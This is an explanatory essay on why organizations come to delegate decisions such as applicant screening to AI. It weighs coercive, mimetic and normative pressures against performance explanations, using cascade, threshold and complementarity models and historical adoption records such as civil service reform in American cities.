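# How coercive, mimetic and normative pressures spread the delegation of decisions to AI

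## Four explanations for why organizations hand decisions to AI

Delegating a decision to AI means letting a system's output determine what a person used to decide. An organization may do this by formal rule, or it may leave a person in charge who almost never overrules the output, which has much the same effect. Employers delegate when software picks the applicants they interview or rates their workers. Courts delegate when a risk score determines whom they release, and insurers delegate when a model determines which claims they pay.

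Delegating decisions to AI may spread because it works, because organizations copy one another, because someone with power over them requires it, or because the professions their staff belong to have come to expect it. Which of these competing explanations is right affects what could persuade an organization to stop. A firm that bought a screening tool to save money has a reason to drop it if the savings fail to appear. If the firm bought the tool because its parent company insisted, it lacks that reason, and showing its managers a study of the tool's error rate will probably change nothing.

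Delegation also differs from adoption, which means acquiring or using a tool or practice. A company can adopt a screening system that its recruiters then ignore. Researchers mostly count adoptions and far less often observe who or what made the decision.

### From advice to automatic rejection

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one post and its recruiters have time to interview ten people. At first, software scores each résumé, and a recruiter reads all 400 with the scores as advice. Later, the recruiter sorts the list by score and reads from the top until the interview slots fill, so nobody has read or rejected application number 300. The ranking is now a default, which a recruiter may depart from at any time but is never prompted to. Finally, the employer lets the software send the rejections itself.

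Hiring systems are at different points along this path. The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned applicants to one of two routes. In the first, a conventional system ranked résumés and recruiters chose from the top. In the second, an AI system interviewed the candidates and only the best performers went on to a human interviewer. Both routes ended with a person, but a machine's output largely determined which applicants that person met. Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about Pymetrics, a vendor of hiring assessments, whose recommendation only puts an applicant into the pool that humans review. Applicants who are not recommended may therefore never be considered by a person.

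It is unclear how many employers let AI reject candidates automatically. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* puts the share of employers whose AI rejects some candidates before any human review at 65%. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reports that 92% of the 25 US recruiters and HR professionals whom the company Enhancv interviewed said their systems do not reject résumés automatically for formatting or content. Résumé vendors produced both figures, and neither deserves much weight. The figures may also be compatible, because a system can automatically reject everyone who answers "no" to a question about work permits without judging their résumés. Enhancv's recruiters blamed the volume and timing of applications for the many candidates who get nowhere. But if recruiters can read only some of the applications,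 the way those applications are sorted determines which candidates they consider.

None of this is bad in itself. Delegation becomes unsafe when the organization cannot show that errors are tolerable, cannot detect them, or cannot resume making the decision itself. Errors in applicant screening are hard to detect because an employer sees how the people it hired perform but never sees how the people it rejected would have done. The employer may also struggle to take screening back if it has let go the recruiters who could read 400 applications. Under this definition, a system that chooses better than the recruiters did can still be unsafe if nobody would notice when it stopped doing so.

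### Why organizations in one field grow alike

DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000) is the standard account of why organizations come to do things the same way. The title borrows a phrase from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought the market economy and the modern state were spreading bureaucracy into every part of life. DiMaggio and Powell thought the state and the professions had since replaced market competition as the driving force, and that efficiency explained less and less of why organizations kept growing more alike.

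Their argument starts from the organizational field, the set of organizations that watch and affect each other, such as rivals, suppliers, regulators and professional bodies. Once a field forms, they argued, "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them". They called this process isomorphism and traced it to three pressures.

Coercive pressure comes from those an organization depends on, such as governments, large customers or parent firms. It need not involve a law. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of later research, describes customers who accept only suppliers with an ISO certificate. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when they are unsure what works, and they tend to copy those that look successful or influential. Normative pressure comes from what professions teach, certify and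 expect of their members. For example, personnel managers who took the same courses bring the same idea of a proper selection procedure to the firms that employ them.

*Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) applies the scheme to government agencies. Its examples of coercive pressure are procurement rules and the GDPR, the European data protection law. Its example of mimetic pressure is agencies copying what looks like best practice in other agencies, and its examples of normative pressure are professional commitments to fairness and auditability. Several of these would slow delegation. The theory explains why organizations converge, and they can converge on caution as well as on automation.

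A case from the paper's origins is a good illustration of how the pressures combine. In the early 1980s DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at work in WNET, New York's public television station, which the Reagan administration's budget cuts had hit hard. Harrison (2024) writes in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* that the station needed to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington (coercive pressure) and also faced the mimetic and normative pressures that build up as an industry professionalizes and staff move between employers. The consultants recommended replacing its small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster. This one case is a poor test of the theory, however, because it can't show which pressure caused the change.

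The paper's hypotheses are more useful for that purpose, because they differ on whom an organization will come to resemble. *The Iron Cage Revisited* predicts that an organization will grow more like one it depends on, especially if its resources come from few sources. An organization that is unsure which means will achieve its ends, or whose goals are vague, will model itself on organizations it sees as successful. One that relies on academic credentials to choose its managers and staff will come to resemble its field as a whole. So a regional bank should end up with its parent's screening tool under coercive pressure, the tool of the bank it most admires under mimetic pressure, and the tool that personnel courses recommend under normative pressure.

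Other hypotheses concern whole fields. Organizations should converge faster where they can see few alternative models and where the technology is uncertain. They should converge further where the field deals heavily with state agencies or is highly professionalized. AI in hiring easily meets the uncertainty condition, because employers have never agreed on what makes a good hire or which software can find one.

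### Legitimacy and work behind the façade

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why organizations adopt practices that might not work. Organizations need legitimacy, which means that others see them as proper organizations that do things the accepted way. Legitimacy brings funding, staff and protection from awkward questions, and an organization can earn it by adopting accepted techniques whether or not they improve the work. Meyer and Rowan called the shared beliefs behind such techniques myths. Organizations take these myths for granted, whether they are true or false.

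In 1977, Meyer and Rowan included personnel selection and data processing among such techniques and wrote that "their use displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence." An AI tool that screens job applicants does both. Another of their examples also fits AI well. Firms commission econometric analyses that perhaps no one reads, understands or believes, because the analyses reassure investors beforehand and let managers show, after a failure, that they decided by rational means. DiMaggio and Powell added that as an innovation spreads, it passes a threshold beyond which adopting it brings legitimacy rather than better performance.

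When the accepted way of doing things fits the actual work badly, organizations resort to decoupling, which means they adopt the practice on paper while the work goes on largely as before. Decoupling succeeds only if nobody looks too closely, so Meyer and Rowan predicted that these organizations would seek to minimize inspection and evaluation, both by their own managers and by outsiders. They observed that hospitals tried to ignore information on cure rates and that public services avoided data about effectiveness. This matters for safety because an organization that delegates decisions to gain legitimacy has a motive not to collect the data that would reveal errors.

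Decoupling can make figures on AI adoption overstate or understate delegation. An employer may announce that it uses AI in hiring while its recruiters work as before, so the figures overstate delegation. They understate it if a written policy requires a human to review every rejection but the reviewer clicks through two hundred an hour, which makes the review a formality. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) predicts something close to this second case for documents that AI helps to write. It expects organizations to converge on verification gates, approval chains and audit procedures, since these signal competence, while daily practice continues to vary. This prediction rests on theory alone. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that decoupling in general has been studied less than its fame suggests.

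### The rival explanation: competition selects what works

According to the performance explanation, organizations try a tool, keep it if it helps and drop it if it does not. Rivals that adopt a useful tool gain a real advantage in cost or quality, and the rest must follow or lose business. Organizations can therefore end up alike without coercive, mimetic or normative pressure, either because they have found that the same tools work or because those that did not adopt them have closed.

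DiMaggio and Powell never denied that this happens. In a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) summarized their argument in 75 words, starting with competition. Where competition is fierce and selection on performance is intense, organizations in the same niche will become similar anyway. The other routes matter only where those conditions are absent, and then only in a well-structured field whose members share a regulator, cannot tell what success depends on, or are subject to professional projects and certification. Meyer and Rowan also placed organizations on a continuum, from those whose output customers can easily judge to those, like schools, whose output hardly anyone can judge.

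The explanations may each be right about different decisions. An employer that hires thousands of call-centre agents a year learns within months whether a new screening method changed how many of them quit, but a ministry that hires six policy analysts a year may never find out. How well a method performs therefore probably influences the employer's decision far more than the ministry's.

There is some evidence of the performance gains this explanation relies on. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a study by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel of 70,000 applicants, in which candidates interviewed by AI were more likely to receive job offers and to stay in their jobs. But a benefit found later can explain an earlier purchase only if the buyer had some sign of it at the time.

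### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts for a tool such as an applicant screener, and another possible cause of that pattern.

| Explanation | Who adopts, and when | What happens if results disappoint | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Organizations with the most to gain locally, such as those with many applicants per post; rivals follow where adopters win on cost or quality | They drop the tool | A vendor sells first to large, busy employers |
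| Imitation | Organizations that can see earlier adopters, above all similar or prestigious ones; local benefit predicts little | They keep it as long as admired peers do | Peers face the same problem at the same time |
| Mandate | Adoption jumps at a date, or bunches at a threshold such as a firm size or contract value | They keep it on paper, and practice may drift back | A product launch or price cut falls on the same date |
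| Norms | Organizations whose managers share training, certificates, associations or consultants | They keep it until the profession changes its advice | Professional networks pass on sound information about what works |

The column on disappointing results matters most to anyone who wants to undo a bad delegation, but it has the least support in the theory. Its entries are inferences from each explanation's logic. Powell has said that if he reviewed the 1983 paper today, he would object, among other things, that it needs an equivalent account of how practices lose their standing, since a new practice often has to displace an old one.

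### Why clustering does not settle the matter

Suppose that eight of the ten large insurers in a city start using the same screening tool within eighteen months. They may have copied each other. Alternatively, the vendor may have halved its price just as application numbers doubled, so that each insurer independently calculated that the tool was worth buying. A regulator may have asked all ten to document their hiring, or their personnel directors may have attended the same certification course. Organizations similar enough to be peers also share suppliers, regulators, labour markets and business schools, and any of these can lead them to the same choice without any copying.

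In statistical studies of adoption, it is often hard to tell these explanations apart. *The Typical Tools for the Job* (Schneiberg and Clemens, 2006) reviews how researchers measure the pressures. They measure coercion by the passage of a law, imitation by the share of firms that have already adopted, and professional influence by membership in a personnel association or a chief executive's elite business degree. Many of these indicators fit more than one explanation. A rising share of earlier adopters should make the next adoption more likely if firms copy blindly, but also if they learn from each other's results or fear that rivals will undercut them.

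Schneiberg and Clemens suggest looking at what people say when the powerful are not listening. Under coercion, people should conform in public but complain, ridicule the practice and try to game the system in private. Under a professional norm, they should defend the practice in private too, and treat breaking it almost as a taboo. When people take the practice for granted, nobody argues for it, and a colleague who proposes an alternative gets blank looks. A recruiter who privately keeps a second list of candidates the software ranked low would be good evidence of a mandate. This kind of evidence is hard to collect, and it can't be found in counts of how many organizations have adopted AI.

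AI adds a source of similarity that the 1983 theory did not have to consider. Employers who never look at each other may still reach the same decisions because they bought from the same vendor. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, calls this an algorithmic monoculture. In a simulation that Fortune describes, researchers had Pymetrics run its models for every applicable position on 1,000 applicants. No applicant was rejected for every position, but an applicant would need to apply to at least 25 positions to bring the chance of rejection by every employer below 0.1%, compared with ten if employers decided independently. *Technohybridism* (2026) similarly argues that organizations that draw on the same few language models may start from text that is already alike, before any of the three pressures acts on it. Similar outputs are therefore weak evidence that organizations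 imitate each other.

The absence of clustering also proves little. Beckert (2010) argues that the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell identified can also make organizations diverge. They can also put conflicting pressures on a single organization. *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (2025) gives the example of auditing, where legal demands for traceability may conflict with pressure to adopt the opaque but efficient AI tools that industry leaders use. Whether organizations appear to converge also depends on how convergence is measured. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research on UK public organizations that found a high degree of isomorphism when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. They judged that, after three decades of research, it was still difficult to say how well the evidence supported the theory.

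### Copying as a way to learn

Imitation only partly deserves its bad reputation. Suppose a firm that hires 50 people a year wants to know whether a screening tool beats its recruiters, so the tool and the recruiters each choose 25 of the hires. If the true share who stay a year is 80% for the tool's picks and 70% for the recruiters', the standard error on the difference is about 12 percentage points. That is larger than the difference itself, and the trial will give the wrong answer about one time in five. If ten similar firms have each run such a trial and eight of them kept the tool, their choices are better evidence than anything the firm could produce alone in a year, so it is sensible to copy them.

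That holds only if the earlier firms decided on their own evidence. Once firms copy others that were themselves copying, as in formal models of cascades, eight adoptions may provide only as much information as two. The later firm also needs to hear about abandonments, which vendors have no reason to advertise, and its applicants must be reasonably similar to those of the firms it follows.

We would therefore expect a firm that copies to learn to care most about peers in a similar situation, and to stop copying them if their results turn bad. A firm that copies for legitimacy would follow the most admired organization, whether or not it is a suitable model. Still and Strang, in a study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarize, examined benchmarking at an elite bank and found that it chose practices from highly prestigious firms and from firms where it had recruited executives. This suggests copying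 for legitimacy more than learning, but does not rule out learning. Firms may have earned their prestige by performing well, and a recruited executive knows from experience whether a practice worked.

Screening tools are an awkward case for either kind of copier, because a firm has no record of how the candidates it rejected would have performed. Even a careful early adopter can check only whether the people it hired were good, not whether the tool wrongly rejected others who were. Looking at ten careful adopters instead of one doesn't supply the missing evidence, since none of them has it.

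## Models of how a practice spreads without proof that it works

In formal models, many firms in a row can adopt a practice on very little evidence even when each firm reasons well, and a practice can also spread among firms that have learned nothing about it. The models are abstract enough to fit both adopting a tool and delegating decisions to it. But a firm can usually find out whether its rivals have bought a screening tool and can rarely find out how often their recruiters overrule it, so models that depend on firms watching each other apply more directly to adoption.

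### Information cascades

An information cascade begins when a firm's best choice is to follow earlier firms, whatever its own evidence suggests. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) developed the idea independently, the latter in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

Suppose firms decide one after another whether to adopt an applicant screener, which is equally likely to be better or worse than their recruiters. Each firm runs a small private trial that gives the right answer 60% of the time. It can see earlier firms' choices but not their trial results. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

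Firm 1 acts on the result of its trial, so firm 2 can infer that result from firm 1's choice. If firm 2's trial gives the same result, firm 2 makes the same choice. If the two results conflict, they cancel out and firm 2 tosses a coin.

Now suppose both firms adopt and firm 3's trial goes against the tool. Firm 3 should compare how likely all this would be if the tool were good and if it were bad:

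- If the tool is good, firm 1 adopts with probability 0.6. Firm 2 then adopts with probability 0.8, which is 0.6 for a favourable trial plus 0.2 for an unfavourable one followed by a lucky toss. Two adoptions have probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and an unfavourable third trial brings this to 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192.
- If the tool is bad, two adoptions have probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28, and an unfavourable third trial brings this to 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168.

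The chance that the tool is good is therefore 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.168), or 53%, so firm 3 adopts it despite its own unfavourable trial. It would also have adopted after a favourable trial, so firm 4 learns nothing from its choice. Firm 4 is then in the same position as firm 3 was, and so is every later firm. The 399 adoptions that firm 400 can see justify only 63% confidence in the tool (0.48 / 0.76), the same as the first two did.

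Two early rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two firms split, which happens 24% of the time, their choices cancel out and firm 3 decides as if it were first. When the tool is bad, the first two firms both adopt it 28% of the time and both reject it 48% of the time. Since a split restarts the process, the wrong cascade eventually forms with probability 0.28 / 0.76, or about 37%. If trials are right with probability *p*, the cascade is right with probability *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten firms is below 0.1%.

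A firm that ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching others barely helps. Yet the firms have enough evidence between them to do much better. Someone who saw the results of a hundred such trials and went with the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The evidence is lost because each firm does what is sensible for itself and gains nothing by revealing its private result to later firms.

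The field does worse when the first firm is slightly better informed than the rest. If firm 1's trial is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, every later firm should follow firm 1 even when its own trial gives the opposite result. The whole field is then right 61% of the time, instead of the 63% it would reach if firm 1's trial were no more accurate than the others. DiMaggio and Powell expected uncertain organizations to model themselves on those that look successful, which can leave a field relying on a single firm's trial.

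Trials also cost money. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of this research, shows that even a small cost can lead every firm after the first to copy instead of running its own trial. If firms also misperceive what others did, the copiers make worse decisions on average than if each had run its own trial. In that case, the few firms that deviate from the majority are better informed than those that follow it. Firms that adopt a tool only on paper could easily cause such misperceptions.

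Cascades depend on choices being coarse. If firms could choose any degree of delegation and others could observe it exactly, each choice would usually reveal something about the evidence behind it, and later firms would keep learning. Banerjee's model is an exception because only one option in its continuous range yields a return, so a firm gains nothing by choosing something close to its predecessor's choice. Adding a single intermediate option may not prevent a cascade. In an example from the 2021 review, each firm's evidence is right 70% of the time and the loss grows with the square of the error. The first firm takes a halfway option whatever its evidence, because its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for the option its evidence favors. Its choice therefore reveals nothing about its evidence, and every later firm makes the same choice.

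A published result can break a cascade even if it is no more accurate than a firm's own trial. Suppose that after 399 adoptions someone publishes one such result, and it is unfavourable. Confidence in the tool falls from 63% to 53%. If a firm's own trial is also unfavourable, its confidence falls to 43% and it rejects the tool, so private evidence affects choices again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 how much repeated publication would help when each signal is right 75% of the time. The chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth decision rose from 81% with no publication to 86% with an average of one published signal per thousand decisions, and to 98% with ten.

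They also cited a rapid reversal among 84 growers in a New Mexico village. The share of growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947 because the hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. This fits a cascade that broke when better information arrived, but the figures would be the same if growers had simply tried the corn and disliked it.

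Publishing results has limits. A weak report that appears before anyone has decided can do as much damage as a leader who is slightly better informed than the rest. Even if every adopter publishes its results, a field can settle on a tolerable option and never try a better one, because there are no results for an option nobody has used. If all employers screen applicants with software, they may never learn what well-trained recruiters with more time would have achieved.

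The main theoretical objection is that wrong cascades cannot last forever if firms occasionally receive extremely strong private evidence, because a firm with such evidence will act on it instead of copying the others. The 2021 review accepts this but points out that learning may still be too slow for an observer to detect.

### Thresholds

Firms in a cascade watch each other for information. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) does not specify a motive. Each actor has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining exceed the costs. A firm might have a threshold of 30 because it trusts the judgment of 30 firms, because its investors will ask questions once 30 firms have adopted, or because the vendor will have fixed the bugs by then.

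Granovetter's main example was a crowd that might riot, but the same arithmetic applies to a hundred firms with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The firm with threshold 0 adopts unprompted, which is enough for the firm with threshold 1 to adopt, then the firm with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred have adopted. If the firm with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but adoption would stop at the first firm because no firm would be willing to be second.

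More generally, if *F*(*x*) is the share of firms whose threshold is at most *x*, and a share *r* has already adopted, the share in the next period is *F*(*r*). Adoption stops rising at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*. A gap among the low thresholds can therefore stop adoption early, and a survey of average enthusiasm for AI would not reveal it. Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A trade journalist might report that the first industry has embraced AI and that the second is sceptical apart from one unusual firm, though 99 of the hundred firms are identical in both.

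A regulator could in principle stop the spread by persuading one early adopter to hold back, but only if every firm adopts exactly when the number of earlier adopters reaches its threshold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated actors who sometimes joined too early or failed to join when they should, with an average error rate of about 3%. The groups had 100 members with thresholds averaging 25, spread so that the outcome was most sensitive to who was in the group. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With the small errors, groups converged on full participation within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined early and triggered others who had been waiting for one more participant. Groups of ten remained unpredictable even after a hundred rounds. Persuading an early adopter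 to hold back is therefore more promising among the ten large insurers in a city than among thousands of employers, where another firm will probably take its place.

One firm's withdrawal could have prevented the spread at the start, but may do nothing to reverse it once other firms have adopted. Suppose all hundred firms have adopted and none has a threshold above 60. If 39 of them dropped the tool, each remaining firm would still see 60 other adopters and have no reason to follow. A firm that has dismissed its recruiters may not leave even when the number of adopters falls below its old threshold.

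### Strategic complementarity

In threshold models, adoption is all or nothing, but a firm can delegate some decisions and keep others. Suppose each firm delegates some share of its hiring decisions, and that share rises by *b* percentage points for every one-point rise in the average for its field. If *b* is positive, the firms' choices are strategic complements, meaning that a firm has more reason to delegate when its rivals delegate more.

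Suppose *b* is 0.5 and a price cut would lead each firm to delegate 10 points more if it ignored the others. The average rises by 10 points. Each firm responds to that rise by delegating another 5 points, then responds to those 5 with 2.5, and so on. The total increase is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 20 points. When *b* is below 1, the total is the initial increase multiplied by 1 / (1 − *b*), so the same 10 points become 12.5 if *b* is 0.2 and 50 if *b* is 0.8. If *b* is 1 or more, the successive increases do not shrink, and delegation rises until something else limits it.

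The multiplier works only when a push reaches the whole field. If one firm in a hundred gets the discount, the average eventually rises by 0.2 points and each of the other 99 firms delegates about 0.1 points more. Comparisons between whole groups therefore overstate how strongly any individual responds, according to *The Social Multiplier*, an economics paper on such effects. An analyst who saw delegation rise by 20 points across an industry after a price cut might conclude that firms care a great deal about price, even though half the rise came from firms reacting to each other.

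A sudden jump in adoption also doesn't show which model is right. The field could have tipped from one stable state to another, as in threshold models, or a large multiplier could have amplified a modest push. Glaeser and Scheinkman, in *Non-Market Interactions*, found that these two kinds of model cannot be told apart empirically.

Complementarity makes it hard for a firm to stop alone. Suppose each firm has reasons of its own to delegate 10% of decisions and *b* is 0.8. Delegation across the field settles at 50%, since 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. If one firm loses all its own reasons, perhaps because an audit shows that the tool adds nothing, it will still delegate about 40%. If all firms lose their own reasons at once, delegation will fall to zero.

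The firms might jointly agree to go back to 10%, the level they would choose if rivals did not matter, which no firm could bring about alone. Each would still prefer 18% (10 + 0.8 × 10) while the others kept to the agreement, so somebody has to check compliance, which is difficult when outsiders can't see who or what made a decision. Whether firms would welcome a limit also depends on why *b* is positive. All of them may welcome one if each delegates mainly to avoid being undercut and the advantages cancel out, but if the tool improves as more firms use it, a limit would make them lose some of that improvement.

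### Learning from rivals or keeping up with them

Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, divided theories of business imitation into two groups. In the first, firms follow others they think have better information. In the second, they imitate to keep up with rivals or to limit rivalry. The cascade model belongs to the first group. A positive *b* among competitors usually fits the second, but it can also arise when firms learn from each other.

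Both motives lead a bank to buy the screener its competitor bought, but only a bank that copied to learn should lose interest when a credible study shows that the tool picks poor candidates. A bank that copied to keep up may already think the tool is mediocre. It bought the tool because it took three weeks to answer applicants and its competitor took two days, and the study does not change that. If the banks agreed to slow down, it would lose its reason for using the tool, but a bank that copied to learn would gain no evidence about whether the tool works.

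The motives can also combine, with worse results than learning alone. Suppose each firm in the cascade example also gains a little from matching the firms before it. Firm 2, which used to be undecided when its trial conflicted with firm 1's choice, now always copies firm 1, and so does every later firm. The field makes the wrong choice 40% of the time instead of 37%, because only firm 1's trial affects the outcome.

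Rivalry can also lead firms to make different choices. If every employer uses the same screener, they all compete for the applicants it ranks highest, and an employer that selects differently can hire good people the others overlooked. In that case *b* is negative. If *b* is −0.5, a common push of 10 points produces a rise of only 6.7 points.

It is hard to tell whether firms copy out of rivalry or to learn by looking at whom they copy. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* examines soft-drink makers in Japan, which duplicate each other's product lines much more than American ones do. It notes that theories of rivalry predict that firms will mimic others with comparable resources. But firms that copy to learn should also prefer comparable firms. Randomized experiments that change what firms know about their rivals are better suited to separating the two motives.

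### Whether shared AI models add another channel

All these models require firms to observe or affect each other. Firms that share a vendor can make similar decisions without doing either, and Endacott and Leonardi (2024) theorize how this might lead to convergence in *Artificial intelligence as a mechanism of algorithmic isomorphism*. The accepted manuscript of their chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, calls the process endogenous because it operates inside the organization, whereas DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures come from outside.

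They argue that a vendor trains its system on data from all its customers, since one customer rarely supplies enough, and then tunes it to choose whatever most often produces a desired result across those customers. They conclude that an organization that lets the system decide gets practices suited to the average user, possibly one in a different line of work, and may not realize it.

Endacott and Leonardi illustrate this with a company that sold an AI agent for scheduling meetings. They interviewed five of its developers and fifteen users, thirteen of them twice. The users had handed over control of their calendars, so the interviews are evidence about delegation as well as adoption. Developers said the agent learned from pooled data on everyone's meetings. Users said it filled their weeks as if they were recruiters or salespeople, who made up a significant portion of the customers. One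 user, who oversaw partnerships for the government, ended up meeting people he would not have chosen to meet.

The interviews make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show that any organizations became more alike. They cover one product, have no comparison group, and rely on users' own impressions. Endacott and Leonardi acknowledge that they may be describing only the spread of a practice, not the institutional process that DiMaggio and Powell had in mind.

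In *Algorithmic isomorphism*, Galang, Nylund and colleagues (2025) define the term as a process in which deep learning algorithms, "rather than human agency", determine the form organizations take. This theoretical claim seems too strong, because people still choose the vendor, decide what the system should optimize and set how far it may act alone. They may make these choices under coercive, mimetic or normative pressure, for example because a parent company told them to.

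Algorithms could also make organizations alike before any of them delegated decisions to AI. *Algorithms and institutional isomorphism* (Carrigan, 2019) summarizes work by Caplan and boyd on news publishers, which changed how their newsrooms operated to suit the algorithms of social media platforms. The publishers depended for readers on algorithms that belonged to someone else, which is close to ordinary coercive pressure. Organizations that share a screening model can become alike without having to adapt to anything.

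There does seem to be an additional channel, but it mostly explains why decisions look alike once organizations have delegated them, not why they delegated in the first place. The exception is when managers ask an AI model whether to automate a task. Suppose each firm in the cascade example replaces its private trial with a question to the same model, which gives every firm the same answer and is right 60% of the time. The firms will then all be wrong together 40% of the time. Pooling a hundred opinions cut the error to 2% when the trials were independent, but it would not reduce the error here because all the opinions come from the same answer. How closely real firms match this example depends on how much the model's advice varies with what each firm tells it about itself.

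Researchers can test the shared-model explanation against imitation. If shared models explain the similarity, two employers in unrelated industries should make more similar decisions when they use the same model, and close rivals that use different models should not. A firm's decisions should also shift when it changes vendor, even if its peers change nothing.

*The Same New Story?*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, proposes a larger but less specific test. The study would follow publicly listed firms from 2015 to 2025 to see whether those that use more AI become more similar to others in their industry. The hypothesis is that early adopters will diverge and later ones will converge. But the index of AI use is based on patents, job advertisements and company disclosures, which do not identify who supplied a firm's model. If the firms did converge, the index could not show whether they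 had copied each other or taken the same advice.

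## Adoption records: civil service rules in cities and quality programs in hospitals

Formal models show how a practice could spread without proof that it works. To find out whether real practices have spread this way, sociologists have often used adoption records, which list the organizations in a field and the year each took up the practice. Two well-known records cover civil service rules in American cities and quality programs in American hospitals. Researchers concluded from them that organizations adopt a practice early to solve a problem and later to follow a norm. Neither record involves AI, but the conclusion could apply equally to screening software.

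### Reading causes from dates

A researcher with an adoption record starts with the organizations that have not adopted a practice by the beginning of a year, and compares the traits of those that adopt it during the year with the traits of those that do not. The researcher then removes the adopters and repeats the comparison for the next year.

Suppose a record covers 1,000 employers, half of them busy (they get many applications per post) and half quiet. In the first year, 25% of the busy employers and 10% of the quiet ones buy a screening tool. That gap is about six standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. By the eleventh year, only 71 busy and 242 quiet employers still lack the tool. About 9% of these busy employers (6) and 5% of the quiet ones (13) buy it that year. This gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance, so the number of applications no longer reliably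 predicts who adopts.

If employers buy the tool to save recruiters' time, those with more applications should always be more likely to buy it. But if they buy it because everyone now expects a proper employer to have one, the number of applications should stop mattering. So if the number of applications predicts adoption less well over time, that looks like evidence that the reason for adopting has changed.

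### Civil service reform in American cities

In the early 1900s most American cities hired through patronage. *Civil Service Adoption in America* (Anzia and Trounstine, 2024) describes how politicians who won an election filled city jobs with their supporters, who then helped them win the next one. Civil service rules replaced this with competitive examinations and barred officials from firing staff for political reasons. Congress introduced such rules for parts of the federal government in the Pendleton Act of 1883. Cities adopted them slowly over the next several decades.

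Civil service reform resembles delegation to AI more than most management practices do, because it replaced a politician's choice with an examination score. But the date a city adopted the rules is only indirect evidence of how far this happened. Politicians could still manipulate examinations and hiring to favour their supporters, though they found it harder to dismiss people without cause. Many early systems covered only some departments, most often police and fire.

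*Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983) compares how civil service reform spread from 1880 to 1935 in cities whose state required it and in cities that were free to choose. New York imposed the requirement in 1883, Massachusetts in 1884 and Ohio in 1902, at first only for police and fire departments. In these states the reform spread quickly, passing directly from the state to each city. Where cities were free to choose, it spread gradually. Before about 1915, the adopters among them tended to be larger and more middle-class, which Tolbert and Zucker measured by low proportions of manufacturing workers and of people who could not read. After that, these traits no longer predicted which cities adopted the reform.

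Civil service rules spread among cities in two stages. Tolbert and Zucker argued that the early cities adopted them to solve specific problems in running their administrations. The data revealed no such problems common to the later adopters, so they must have had another reason, most likely that civil service had become what a properly run city was supposed to have. This pattern fits DiMaggio and Powell's idea of a legitimacy threshold and shows roughly when cities reached it.

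The finding about state requirements is the more secure of the two because the laws record when and where the pressure applied. Cities subject to these laws behaved differently from cities in other states. Legislators may have passed such laws where cities were already willing to adopt the rules, which would exaggerate the effect, but it is hard to believe that the laws made no difference.

Tolbert and Zucker did not measure legitimacy. They inferred it from the failure of other variables to predict late adoption, and other factors they left out could have produced the same result. Their account of early adoption as a response to cities' administrative needs is also open to question. A large city may well have administrative problems that examinations help to solve, but a large middle class may have predicted early adoption because middle-class voters wanted the reform, whether or not the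 city government needed it.

### Other reasons for a predictor to fade

The example of the 1,000 employers shows how the two-stage pattern can arise without legitimacy playing a part. Its figures come from a model in which employers ignore one another and the tool saves all of them money. The savings are large at 80% of the busy employers and 20% of the quiet ones, and small at the rest. The researcher can count applications but cannot see the savings. Each year, among employers that have not yet bought the tool, 30% of those with large potential savings and 5% of those with small ones buy it.

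In the first year, 25% of busy employers adopt the tool (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%), compared with 10% of quiet ones (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). After ten years, nearly every employer with large savings to make has bought it. Such employers make up only 16% of the busy employers still without the tool and 1% of the quiet ones. The remaining employers in the two groups are more alike, so their adoption rates are closer.

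The objection that those with most to gain have already adopted can explain why a predictor fades only if the predictor is an imperfect measure of the benefit. Suppose every busy employer had a 25% chance of adopting each year and every quiet one had a 10% chance. Among employers that had not yet adopted, the rates would still be 25% and 10% in the eleventh year. The researcher would have fewer busy employers to count, so the estimated difference would be less precise, but it would not shrink. City size and the share of manufacturing workers are certainly imperfect measures of what a city stood to gain from civil service rules.

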